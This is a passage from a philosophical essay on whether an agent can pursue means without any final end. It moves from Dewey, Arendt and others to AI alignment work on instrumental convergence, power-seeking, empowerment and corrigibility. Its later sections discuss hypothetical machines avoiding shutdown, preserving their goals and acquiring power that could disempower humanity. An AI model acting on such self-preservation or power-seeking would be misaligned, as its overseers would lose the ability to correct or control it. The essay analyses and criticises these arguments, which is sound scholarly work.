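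Nissen seems right that the distinction between means and ends survives. Dewey needs it himself to criticize *mere* means. But he can give up the claim that means and ends are the same sort of thing and still hold that one thing can be both, and that learning about the means can change the end. He also sometimes recognized means that, like scaffolding, are external to their end. In *Art as Experience* (1934), he contrasts a traveller who would gladly skip the journey with one who enjoys moving about and looking at things. For the first traveller, the journey is a purely external means.

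Money is about as external to its end as a means can be. Bricks become part of the house and practice becomes part of the pianist's skill, but the $18 a woman pays for dinner does not become part of the meal. Money is therefore a better example of how easily means and ends can be separated than of how they merge.

In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, the economist Murray Rothbard defends the distinction between means and ends against unnamed critics who say that the two often fuse. He argues that anyone who acts on purpose is trying to reach some end by some means, so the distinction is part of the logic of action. Dewey could accept both this argument and the fact that the same thing can be a means and an end, as when a man takes a job for the pay and also because he likes the work.

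But Rothbard adds that "any desire for money is a desire for a means to other ends". This rules out both the trader and the lover of money, which is odd because he has just allowed that means can become ends. He could reply that a miser wants shiny metal or large numbers rather than money as such, but Simmel's miser wants the power to buy things and never uses it. Misers are therefore a counterexample if Rothbard is describing people, and if he is defining the desire for money, he has only given the miser's desire another name.

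An older complaint is that Dewey's own ideal lacks a final end. He held that the purpose of education is growth, and he wrote in *Democracy and Education* that growth is relative to nothing except more growth. That sounds like Marx's merchant, who makes money in order to make more of it. Randolph Bourne, a former admirer, made a political version of the complaint in 1917, after Dewey supported America's entry into the First World War. According to Bourne, young people trained in Dewey's philosophy had all the skills to run a society but were vague about what kind of society they wanted.

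Burglars can also grow, by getting better at burglary. Dewey answers in *Experience and Education* (1938) that we have to ask whether growth in one direction helps or hinders growth in general. A career in burglary presumably hinders growth in many other directions. Forty years of trading might do the same if they leave a person unable to enjoy anything else.

Growth still isn't a final end, so Dewey's account won't satisfy people who think a life needs one. But each stage of a person's growth is supposed to be worth living through, whereas the merchant, if she trades only for the balance, would gladly skip the trading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for Dewey, wanting to skip to the end of all inquiry and see what is ultimately valuable would amount to wanting to skip human life.

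### What is the use of use?

Max Horkheimer, a philosopher of the Frankfurt School, had a gloomier view of modern reasoning. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) he distinguished objective reason, which is judging whether ends are reasonable, from subjective reason, which is finding means to ends that people take for granted. He thought modern people had come to recognise only subjective reason, and he mentions a boy who looked up at the moon and asked his father what it was supposed to advertise. On this view of reason, people can call a walk by the river reasonable if it restores a man's health and makes him fit for work, but not just because the river is beautiful.

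If reason is only the ability to find means, nobody can call the trader unreasonable for lacking an end, and her skill at finding means makes her excellent at reasoning. Horkheimer would take this as evidence that something is wrong with that conception of reason.

Horkheimer thought pragmatism was part of the problem, which is a harsh judgment of Dewey, who spent years urging people to examine their ends. But they disagreed about the basis for that examination. Dewey tested an end against its consequences and against other things people care about, while Horkheimer wanted a truth about ends that didn't depend on anyone's attachments. If there is such a truth, it could be grounds for condemning the trader's life even though she cares about nothing, and Dewey's method couldn't provide those grounds. However, Horkheimer didn't claim to have found this truth, and he rejected attempts to supply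 it by reviving medieval philosophy.

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt repeats a question from the eighteenth-century writer Gotthold Lessing, "And what is the use of use?" She traces the problem to the way a craftsman thinks. The table justifies cutting up the wood, and the wood justifies felling the tree. But the finished table is itself useful for something else, and a person who judges everything by its use must then ask what that is useful for.

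Hannah Arendt distinguishes what we do "in order to" get a result from what we do "for the sake of" something that gives the whole activity meaning. She argues that "utility established as meaning generates meaninglessness." A carpenter saws in order to make a table, but we can't explain why he should make useful things at all by saying that they are useful.

Arendt's distinction also explains why it doesn't help the trader to say that money would be useful for anything. Being useful for anything is still only a kind of usefulness, so it doesn't explain what all the usefulness is for. She also doesn't think meaning is a result we could achieve and then be done with, as a carpenter is done with a table once he has made it.

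### Whether the trader has a reason to want something

These criticisms don't give the agent herself a reason to change. She could agree with everything Arendt says and carry on as before. Some more recent philosophers treat forming ends as part of practical reasoning. This approach is more promising because she is good at practical reasoning.

Harry Frankfurt argues in "On the Usefulness of Final Ends" (1992) that final ends are themselves useful because they give us something useful to do. This adds to the usual view that useful activities get their value from the ends they serve. Suppose a woman starts restoring an old boat. She wants the boat, but she also gains a reason to learn carpentry and look for timber. Someone with no final ends would have nothing worth doing, and Frankfurt regards the resulting boredom as a serious threat to their mental life.

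The trader has plenty to do, but by her own account none of it is useful, because it serves nothing she wants. Taking up the boat would give her trading a use for the first time, but that is a reason to take it up only if she minds living without useful activity. If she does mind, she already has a final end, though a rather general one, and she isn't a pure accumulator. If she doesn't, the usefulness of having a final end gives her no reason to adopt one.

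Perhaps an agent with money but no final end could adopt an end to give her money a use. If she came to want a new hospital for her town, five million dollars that had been useless to her would become a means without her trading anything. An agent who wanted to have as many *means* as possible should welcome this. But that agent would care about having means for its own sake, and so would resemble Simmel's miser.

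If the trader cares only about the size of the balance, she has reason to avoid acquiring most ends, because people who want things tend to buy them. A love of sailing, for example, would lead her to spend money. But a strong wish to be richer than her colleague might be worth acquiring, because it would make her work harder and cost her nothing.

In "Choosing Ends" (1994), David Schmidtz describes another way to arrive at final ends. He calls an end maieutic, after the Greek word for midwifery, if we achieve it by coming to have other ends. For example, a school-leaver who wants to settle on a career may do so by becoming devoted to medicine. She then wants to practise medicine for its own sake, not as a way of settling on a career. So a person can have a good reason for acquiring a final end without turning that end into a means.

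If the trader wanted to find something to live for, she would have a maieutic end, and it would change how she spent her time. Suppose that if she trades until she is sixty, she will have $10 million and one chance in a thousand that something will have caught her interest. If she takes five years off to try things, she will have only $6 million, but one chance in ten. Multiplying the money by the chance that she finds a use for it gives $10,000 in the first case and $600,000 in the second. A very small chance of someday wanting to build an observatory, which seemed to justify a lifetime of making money, may be a better reason to try astronomy.

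But she has to want to find something, and Nagel's principle that a reason she will have later is already a reason to prepare doesn't supply that desire. If she never takes an interest in anything, she will have no later reason that she failed to prepare for. Similarly, someone who knows he will owe money next year should save for it, but he doesn't have to take on debt so that he has something to pay.

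Sergio Tenenbaum's work raises the possibility that the agent already has an end she hasn't recognised. In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) he argues that many of our ends are indeterminate. A man writing a book may not have decided how long or how good it must be, or when he has to finish. The end still guides him, because he has to do enough writing to produce a book. He can also fail without being irrational at any particular moment. He can spend any one afternoon tidying his desk and still write the book, but he won't write it if he tidies his desk every afternoon for ten years.

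The trader may want something as vague as a decent life, even though she truthfully told her friends that there was nothing she wanted to buy. If so, she does have a purpose, and her mistake is like the author's. Each day of trading would be compatible with a decent life, but a whole career of it might not be. But even a vague end should make some difference to what she does. If she would turn down a profitable deal because it would lose her all her friends, that is some evidence that she wants a decent life. If she would turn down a deal only because it would leave her with less money, it is hard to see what her wanting a decent life amounts to.

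Dewey's throwers and shooters didn't need a reason to acquire their first ends, because they were already moving about and happened to like some of what followed. A human trader will probably acquire ends in the same way if she spends time outside the office, whatever she now expects. Reasoning can then help her a great deal, since she can compare what different ends require, revise her plans and learn to like new things. But a pure accumulator that neither liked nor minded anything could work out exactly which ends would be useful to have and still have no reason to adopt one. It would also have little reason to refuse one, unless pursuing it would use up a lot of money or power.

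## Measuring power or options without a goal

An agent with no final end could still try to get as much power or keep as many options open as possible, but it would have to be able to tell when it has more of either. Even for money, there is no single measure of how much it can buy once the prices of bread and rent change by different amounts. Power and options don't come in units, so somebody has to decide how to count them.

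### Useful for almost any goal

Most careful attempts to measure power without specifying a goal come from people who want to predict what machines with unknown goals will do. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the standard statement of instrumental convergence. Some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, intelligence, better technology and resources. For example, more computers could help both a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi and one whose goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach.

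The instrumental convergence thesis assumes that these machines have final goals, even if we don't know what they are. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* explains this with plane tickets. Nearly everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, so we can't conclude that they all enjoy buying tickets and would gladly buy another. The trader is like someone who buys tickets all her life and has nowhere to go, and the thesis gives us no reason to expect such a person. Bostrom says that a powerful machine might not develop a technology if it foresaw no use for it.

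His argument does explain how a modest end can lead to unlimited acquisition. Suppose a machine wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly or that all 32 meet the specification, so it uses extra resources to check, and then checks again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking doesn't require giving up anything the machine cares about, it will go on acquiring resources to check with. Aristotle said that the end limits the means, as making a table limits how many hammers are useful. The machine's end limits the number of paperclips but not the effort it can put into making sure of them.

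Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model the argument mathematically. They divide the universe into regions and define the agent's utility as the sum of what it gets from the final state of each region. Some of the agent's actions require resources. Extra resources never make the agent worse off, because it can leave them unused, so it will often take resources from a region it doesn't care about and use them in one it does. If it is indifferent to every region, as the trader would be, extra resources neither help nor harm it.

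### Power over a plot of land

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks whether we can rank situations by how much power they give an agent when we know nothing about its goals. On his account, an agent's power in a situation depends on which lotteries over outcomes it could choose there.

Suppose an empty plot of land will become a park, a school or a car park, and a new councillor can join committee A or committee B. We have no idea which outcome she prefers. Tarsney models this ignorance by assigning her utilities at random, without favouring any outcome or ruling out any preferences except complete indifference. He then considers four ways A could give her more power than B.

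The simplest is that A offers everything B does and something else. If A lets her choose between the park and the school, and B can only give her the park, she is more likely to join A. She will join A if she prefers the school. If she prefers the park, the committees are equally good and she can toss a coin. Ignoring the possibility that she likes both equally, there is a 75% chance that she will join A.

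A more demanding relation requires A to widen her choices in every direction. Suppose that if she joins B, each of three outcomes has a one-in-three chance, whatever she does. If she joins A, she can raise any one of them to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. A is then better whatever she wants, and Tarsney proves that an agent in her position will choose it with probability one. He suggests that money, energy and computing power give an agent roughly this advantage, though he admits that this takes a fair amount of idealisation.

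Real choices usually close off something, so these two relations seldom apply. Tarsney's third relation therefore ignores which outcomes an agent can bring about. If A offers the park or the school and B offers only the car park, A doesn't include B, but it would if we swapped the labels on the park and the car park. In such cases the councillor is at least as likely to join A as B, but not necessarily more likely. Suppose the car park has a one-in-six chance whatever she does. B gives the park a chance of 1/2 and the school 1/3. A lets her either swap those two chances or give the park 1/6 and the school 2/3. Both of A's options are worse for the park and better for the school than B's only option, so she will join A if she prefers the school and B if she prefers the park. Since we have no idea which she prefers, we can't say she is more likely to join A.

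The fourth relation combines the second and third. A must contain a relabelled version of everything B offers and extend beyond it in every direction. That does make her more likely to join A, although someone who loves car parks may still choose a committee that favours them.

These results leave out only agents like the trader. Tarsney excludes complete indifference because a system like that "has, in effect, no final goals" and doesn't seem to be a genuine agent. If we include it, every committee is equally good for the trader, even one that could do anything. Tarsney's agents choose at random between equally good options, so the trader would choose that way between supreme power and none.

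### A veto or a push

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of committees if having more power is supposed to make a position more attractive to an agent whose goals we don't know.

Suppose A can veto one of three outcomes, which leaves the other two with a 50% chance each. B can raise one outcome's chance to 60%, which leaves the others with 20% each. A councillor who hates the car park and likes the other two outcomes equally should choose the veto, because it guarantees her something she likes, while the push would give her only an 80% chance. A councillor who cares only about the park should choose the push, which gives her a 60% chance instead of 50%. The veto will be more popular if most agents are easy to please, and the push will be if most are hard to please. We can't say which gives more power until we know something about their goals.

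We can still define a numerical measure. Tarsney mentions one that is the average, over all events, of the highest probability the agent could give each event, where an event might be "the park" or "the park or the school". The veto scores 0.69 and the push 0.65. But the woman who cares only about the park will still choose the push, and she won't be making a mistake. The bread and rent example raised the same problem, with prices instead of probabilities.

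Absolute power is an exception. Whatever an agent wants, it can't do better than being able to bring about any outcome for certain, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining that much power than about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and may rule out a quiet life.

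Absolute power in this sense can be over something minor. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that if any one of them suggested a topping, the rest would agree. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, but that power is worth having only to those who care about toppings.

### Wanting the money and robbing the bank

An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that some things are useful for many goals to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument that power-seeking AI could be catastrophic depends on a much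 stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems he examines establish this.

Tarsney gives a partial reply. He allows that an agent might dislike seeking power as such, so we can never be certain that it will choose power. But if we know nothing about the agent, he says, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, and power may still be the more likely choice.

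Thorstad doubts that we should reason from such complete ignorance. In his example, he assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. If we swap the numbers, we get a possible person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. He thinks the same may be true of machines that are reasonably good at learning values. If so, we need to know how people train them, which we can't learn by counting possible preferences.

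A more basic difference between the trader and Thorstad is that she has no final ends. He leaves the bank alone because robbing it would damage his other final ends. Without any final ends, she has no reason either to rob the bank or to leave it alone.

Thorstad also raises a problem for counting options. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain environments, most ways of assigning rewards to states favour keeping options open, and they argued that machines would therefore tend to avoid shutdown. In a simplified version of their argument, a machine can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of three states. If each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, the machine will avoid shutdown three times out of four.

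Thorstad suggests replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a network of states from which the machine can never return, and in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, the same reasoning implies that three out of four machines will go there. A sensible machine would presumably recognise that these states are much alike. Its designers would then have to decide which states differ enough to count as separate options, instead of just counting states, and a difference that matters to one agent may not matter to another.

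### Options measured in bits

Some researchers have nevertheless built agents whose only task is to have options. Others have proposed agents with no final goals at all, which is a different idea. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the best-known measure of options. They observed that sugar gives a bacterium more places to go, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities, and wanted one quantity that would cover all three cases.

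They define an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later senses. A channel's capacity is the most information that anyone could send through it, so empowerment measures how much of a message the agent could send to its own future sensors by acting on the world:

empowerment = the highest possible I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's next few actions and S is what it senses afterwards. I(A; S) is the average number of bits someone would learn about the actions by seeing only S. It depends on how often the agent takes each sequence of actions, so we use the frequencies that make it highest.

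For example, a robot on a grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions, and it senses its position. From an open square it can reach five squares in one step. If it chooses among them at random, its new position shows exactly which move it made, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If it looks two steps ahead, it can reach 13 squares from an open square (3.70 bits) and six from the corner (2.58 bits). A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore leave the corner.

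Empowerment measures the agent's influence over what happens to it, not the variety of things that might happen. If the wind blew the robot to a random square regardless of what the robot did, the robot could end up in many places, but its empowerment would be zero.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, another paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put a box on the grid and let the robot look five steps ahead. Far from the box, the robot can reach 61 squares, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A fixed box gets in the way, so empowerment falls slightly near it. If the robot can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the robot can bring about over 200 combinations of its position and the box's. A robot seeking empowerment would therefore go and stand by a movable box, even though it has not been given a goal involving boxes.

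They also explain how to add a predator. Once the predator has eaten the robot, all the robot's actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. Since the robot needs to survive to have options, it has a reason to run away even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

### Balancing, dancing and doing nothing in particular

In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) tried the idea on a standard control engineering exercise, in which a cart has to move back and forth to keep a pole upright. Engineers normally make an upright pole the goal, but here the only objective was to maximise empowerment. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* reports that this objective worked for balancing the pole. Presumably it worked because a small push can send an upright pole in either direction, while a fallen pole is harder to influence.

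Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer got similar behaviour in "Causal Entropic Forces" (2013). They simulated objects under an invented force that pushes them towards states with more varied possible futures:

F = T ∇S

S is the entropy, roughly the variety, of the paths the object could follow over a fixed period. ∇S points in the direction in which that variety increases fastest, and T sets the strength of the push. In simulations, a particle in a box drifted to the middle, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and held it there. In another, a disc too big to enter a tube used a smaller disc to free a third one from inside it.

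In 2024 Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues published "Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space". Their agents maximise the variety of actions they take and states they pass through, with later variety counting for less. Food is valuable to them only because an agent without energy can't keep moving. When one of them controls a cart and pole, it swings the pole around in many different ways without letting it fall, instead of holding it still. The researchers call this behaviour dancing.

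An agent that maximises empowerment doesn't have to be as active as the dancing agent. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains that such an agent calculates only how it *could* affect the world and doesn't have to carry any of this out. It resembles Simmel's miser, who was satisfied with the power stored in his money, while the dancing agent is closer to Simmel's spendthrift.

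### Which options count

The robot on the grid easily passes two tests of coherence. Its preferences are consistent because every position has a number, and it is goal-directed because it approaches a box it can push and avoids one it can't. But someone had to make several decisions before "more options" had a definite meaning.

One decision is what the robot can sense. If it senses only its own position, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even beside a movable box, so it has no reason to approach the box. The designer has changed only the robot's sensor, not the world or what the robot can do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this decision explicit by including in its formula a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. It also adds noise to what the agent observes, because otherwise the agent could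 distinguish infinitely many futures and its empowerment could be infinite. The measured number of options therefore depends partly on how much noise the designer adds.

The designer also has to choose how far ahead the agent looks. A robot that looks five steps ahead has no reason to approach a box ten squares away, because its empowerment is the same as it would be on an empty grid. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats empowerment as a capacity relative to a given horizon and resolution.

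Measuring options in bits also determines the robot's attitude to risk, as taking logarithms did for the gambler with the biased coin. Suppose the robot can have nine reachable squares for certain, or toss a fair coin to get either 25 squares or just the one it is standing on. Wanting more options doesn't settle which it should choose. If we count squares, the gamble is better, because it averages 13. If we count bits, the nine certain squares are better, because they are worth 3.17 bits and the gamble averages 2.32.

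The most serious problem is that an agent can have many options that are no use for anything. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this in *Empowerment* with a creature that lives in the dark but can produce a flash and see it. Evolution for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash was useful in any ordinary sense.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot that maximises a person's empowerment leaves her unable to reach her goal. She has one of four goals, and the robot doesn't know which. It can either help her or give her a board with seven switches that do nothing useful. If it helps, she can reach any of the four goals at any of three steps, or reach none. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits of empowerment.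 If it gives her the board, she can't reach any goal, but at each step she can flip one of the seven switches or leave them alone. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits, so a robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the board.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this with a measure of power by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, which starts from a list of goals a person might have. For each goal, it takes the probability that she would achieve it if she tried. In its simplest form, it adds these probabilities and takes the logarithm. With the robot's help, she is certain to achieve whichever of the four goals she tries for, so her power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With the switches, the sum is zero and her power is minus infinity. This measure gives the sensible answer only because it includes a list of goals.

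Empowerment does better when there are no useless options. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment and the goal-based measure agreed on which of two states was better about four times out of five. So empowerment can be a reasonable guide to someone's ability to get what she wants, as long as the designer has left out every outcome she couldn't want.

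That is also roughly how Klyubin and colleagues first recommend it. They say that seeking "more power, money and control" is a good rule of thumb when one doesn't know what to do. This is good advice for a saver who will have purposes later, as it would be for Kreps's diner. When the saver finds something she wants, she can stop following the rule and give up some of her options to get it.

The robot can't do that, because it has nothing else to want. Its designers can say what its options are for, since they hope empowerment will help creatures survive and adapt, but they didn't give the robot that purpose. They describe empowerment as a utility function and gave the robot no other. Keeping options open is normally a means, but here it is the robot's final end. The robot therefore wants options as the lover of money wants money, and it isn't a pure accumulator.

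## Agents with instrumental goals only, and how behaviour could reveal them

The robot that keeps its options open has a final end because its designers gave it one. In January 2025 the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell suggested designing a mind without a final end. It would have only the kind of goals that people usually have as means to something else, and Wentworth and Lorell hoped this would make it safer.

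### Cocoa and broken eggs

Suppose a man wants one chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. He has run out of cocoa and has to go and buy some. He will mind if he smashes the eggs on his way out, because the cake needs eggs too. His goal of getting cocoa therefore comes with an implicit limit, that he must not spoil anything else he needs for the cake. His goal of making the cake has no such limit, because he doesn't want the cake for anything further. He won't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done.

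Now suppose a chef wants only the long-term success of her restaurant, and a customer orders a chocolate cake. She doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so she should avoid wasting ingredients or breaking tools that any likely dish would need. She also has to be predictable and let the other chefs in the kitchen see what she is doing, because if she moves the eggs without telling anyone, they will waste time looking for them.

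Wentworth and Lorell think instrumental convergence looks much more benign in this kitchen. Nearly every dish needs clean plates, counter space and money. A chef whose final goal was this one cake might grab all the plates in case they came in useful. A chef who bakes it for the restaurant's sake leaves the spare plates for the other chefs, and washes a few when she is less busy than they are.

This behaviour resembles corrigibility, which alignment researchers have long wanted from AI systems. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off, and it doesn't hide what it is doing. The chef, however, is considerate only to people who share her goal, and she might willingly harm a taxi driver in another city. But if nearly everybody needs the same few general-purpose means, a mind that took care not to interfere with those would rarely obstruct anyone, whatever their goals. It could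 do this without knowing what the final goal was, so Wentworth and Lorell ask whether it needs one at all. A general-purpose mind has to handle subgoals anyway, so it might be simpler to give it only subgoals.

### Who needs the eggs?

In both examples, though, the limits come from the final goal. The man protects the eggs because he wants a cake. If he stops wanting the cake, he has no reason to protect the eggs or buy cocoa.

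The final goal also settles conflicts between subgoals. Suppose the kitchen has six eggs left. One chef could use them in a cake that sells for $30, and another could make two omelettes that sell for $12 each. If both chefs care about the restaurant's takings, they will use the eggs for the cake. If each cares only about not making things harder for the other, both will leave the eggs in the fridge until they go off, as in Tarsney's example of the deferential friends and their pizza.

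Dropping a subgoal is also easy when it serves a further goal. A chef baking for a customer stops if the customer walks out. It isn't clear what would give a mind with only subgoals a similar reason to stop, which is awkward for a proposal about accepting correction.

Max Harms, another alignment researcher, predicted that such an agent would turn everything into batteries, computers and robots. Batteries store energy for any purpose, computers can plan almost anything and robots can carry out the plans. If only general-purpose means count, the bricks in a school would be better used elsewhere. Wentworth and Lorell's chef would object that she washes plates so that the other chefs can use them, but that means she cares whether they get their cooking done, which is an end.

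Lucius Bushnaq replied that some specification of goals remains. That seems right, since even "don't get in the way of what people are likely to want" depends on what those likely wants are and how much each one matters. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example of the useless switches supports the same point, because the measure that gave the sensible answer included a list of goals. An agent with such a list is like Kant's parents, who equip a child for ends she hasn't chosen yet.

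Training might still build the limits in directly. Wentworth and Lorell suggest training a system to solve shared problems alongside copies of itself or other systems, and seeing what happens. The trained system might leave plates for others simply because it is disposed to, much as Quinn's man turns on radios. I can imagine this working well in kitchens. But in an unfamiliar situation, a considerate agent has to work out what other people need, and a disposition to leave plates alone won't help with that.

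They also propose theoretical work in which researchers would take a class of optimisation problems, break each problem into subproblems, and write down the limits that each subproblem places on how the others may be solved. This could be useful, but every problem in the class would come with something to optimise. The work would therefore show what limits a final goal creates, but leave open whether those limits can remain once that goal is removed.

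Even if the proposal works, it doesn't produce a pure accumulator. The chef who looks after the plates isn't trying to have as many as possible.

### Land on means as the only ends

The philosopher Nick Land goes further than Wentworth and Lorell and holds that certain means are the only ends. He argues against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017) quotes Land as saying that the drives Omohundro described, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land says nature has "never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that every final end is a means that has overgrown. He gives first place to intelligence that uses itself to become more intelligent.

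Pollack finds the historical claim plausible. If nature is all there is, people are presumably moved by loyalty and love because these helped their ancestors pass on their genes. But this history is a poor argument for Land's conclusion. If loyalty began as a means and people now value it for its own sake, then it is also a real purpose, and self-preservation and the rest are not the only ones. Mill gave a similar account of virtue and thought it showed that virtue had become an end.

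In a version of the argument based on Nietzsche, *Artificial Will* claims that an intelligent being needs resources and cunning to get whatever it wants, so acquiring means is "the true transcendental end of intelligence". This confuses what an activity requires with what it aims at. Singing requires breathing, for example, but hardly anyone sings in order to breathe.

Land has a better argument from competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* defends him by denying that a growing intelligence would keep serving "a fixed little payload", meaning an unchanging final goal. Suppose one machine's only goal is to improve itself, and it grows by 5% a year. A second machine's goal is to calculate digits of pi, which reduces its growth to 4%. After a century the first has grown 132-fold and the second 51-fold, and the first may be able to displace the second.

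The second machine can anticipate this, however, and put off calculating pi until it has no rivals left. Until then it will do whatever the first machine does, so selection can't separate the two, just as Blume and Easley's market couldn't separate the equally patient opera lover and gambler. Keeping a goal intact through many redesigns may put the second machine at a disadvantage, and if that disadvantage is large, Land has a point. If its rivals never go away, the machine may never calculate pi, like the woman who never holds her party, but it would still want to.

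A defender of the orthogonality thesis can also object that the pi machine would have no reason to give up its goal. Both sides agree that it will probably improve itself and gather resources. But it judges changes by how many digits of pi they will bring, and it would expect far fewer if it came to care about intelligence instead, as Land expects it to once it sees that digits are a silly thing to want. And if engineers could build a machine whose only final goal was self-improvement, they could presumably build one with some other final goal, as the orthogonality thesis says.

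If Land is right about future machines, they will want intelligence for its own sake, as the lover of money wants money. Intelligence would then be their final end, so we would not need a new category of agent to describe them.

### Ngo on genes

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thinks the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is confused. He compares it to dividing genes into those that help an organism to reproduce and those that reproduction is *for*. Reproduction isn't for the sake of any particular genes, but putting a plant's chlorophyll genes in the second group would still make good predictions, because they seldom change and the plant's other genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on. The chlorophyll genes seldom change because they came early, and so many later genes now depend on them that they are hard to replace.

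Ngo thinks human goals develop in a similar way. A child starts with a few goals and finds strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become goals themselves, which need their own strategies. We can then describe which goals have power over which others, and which would be easiest to replace, without calling any of them final.

On this view, gathering resources is also a way of forming values. Ngo contrasts this with a picture he associates with Bostrom, in which an agent accumulates resources for a long time and then spends them all on whatever it wanted from the start. He would perhaps tell the trader that she is still working out what she wants, and that making money is part of how she will do it.

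There are several objections to giving up the distinction between instrumental and final goals. A woman who eats spinach because she thinks it is healthy will stop when she learns that it isn't, but she won't stop if she likes the taste. That difference is real however she came to like it. Many people also do a job for forty years without growing to love it, so strategies don't always become goals. And new goals can be bad for the old ones. A small charity that grows into a huge company may come to care about profits and publicity. If its founders could have pressed a button, with no downside, to make sure that the money would go to the original cause, it is hard to see why they shouldn't have.

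Ngo's description doesn't help much with the case of the trader. Making money is about as close to a final goal as his description allows, because it controls everything else she does, isn't controlled by anything else, and would be very hard to replace. If we give up the distinction between final and instrumental goals, she is no longer puzzling, but only because we can no longer say how she differs from someone who values money for its own sake.

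### Marian's wall

Such an agent might once have had a final end and dropped it. Instrumental convergence usually includes a drive to keep one's goals, since an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires agents to keep their goals. The abstract distinguishes means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that an agent can abandon its goal without being means-irrational.

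Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and stays in bed on the second day. She worked on the goal on the first day, and by the second she no longer wanted the wall to be blue, so she didn't neglect a goal on any day when she had it.

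Southan and colleagues claim only that giving up a goal isn't instrumentally irrational. They accept that keeping a goal normally helps an agent achieve it, and they don't predict that machines will give up their goals.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic says that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and knows there won't be one unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational for an agent to make sure she will later lack the means to her goal, for instance by giving away her paint. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because she will never fail at a goal while she still has it.

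I think the critic is right. Consider a dying man who wants his children to have enough to live on. By the time they run out of money he will have no goals, because he will be dead. He would still be foolish to cancel his life insurance today. If it matters only whether he has the goal at the moment of failure, we can't criticise him for cancelling it.

Some of the disagreement is about what having a goal involves. Another participant contrasts an agent that judges the whole future by what it values now with an agent that judges each moment by what it will value then. The first has reason to protect its goal, while the second could do best by switching at once to a goal that is extremely easy to satisfy. Southan replies that the argument doesn't depend on any particular utility function, and that a goal is just an end that the agent intends to bring about. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow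 uses decision theory and finds that even if an agent's desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality favours choices that preserve them.

Even if Southan and colleagues are right, they explain only how the trader could lose her end. Once Marian no longer cares about the wall, she has no reason to keep buying blue paint.

### The twitching robot

Whether any real agent has only instrumental goals is partly a question about behaviour. One approach is to assume that sensible agents act as if they had a utility function, and then check whether money appears in it. Coherence arguments are supposed to support this assumption. According to them, somebody can exploit an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function, as with the tenant with the three flats, so a capable agent should come to choose as if it were maximising something.

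Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out in 2018 that maximising expected utility doesn't make an agent goal-directed. A utility function can assign numbers to whole histories of the world. For a robot that only twitches, it could assign 1 to every history in which the robot twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to all the others. The robot then maximises its expected utility perfectly, but it would keep twitching whatever the consequences.

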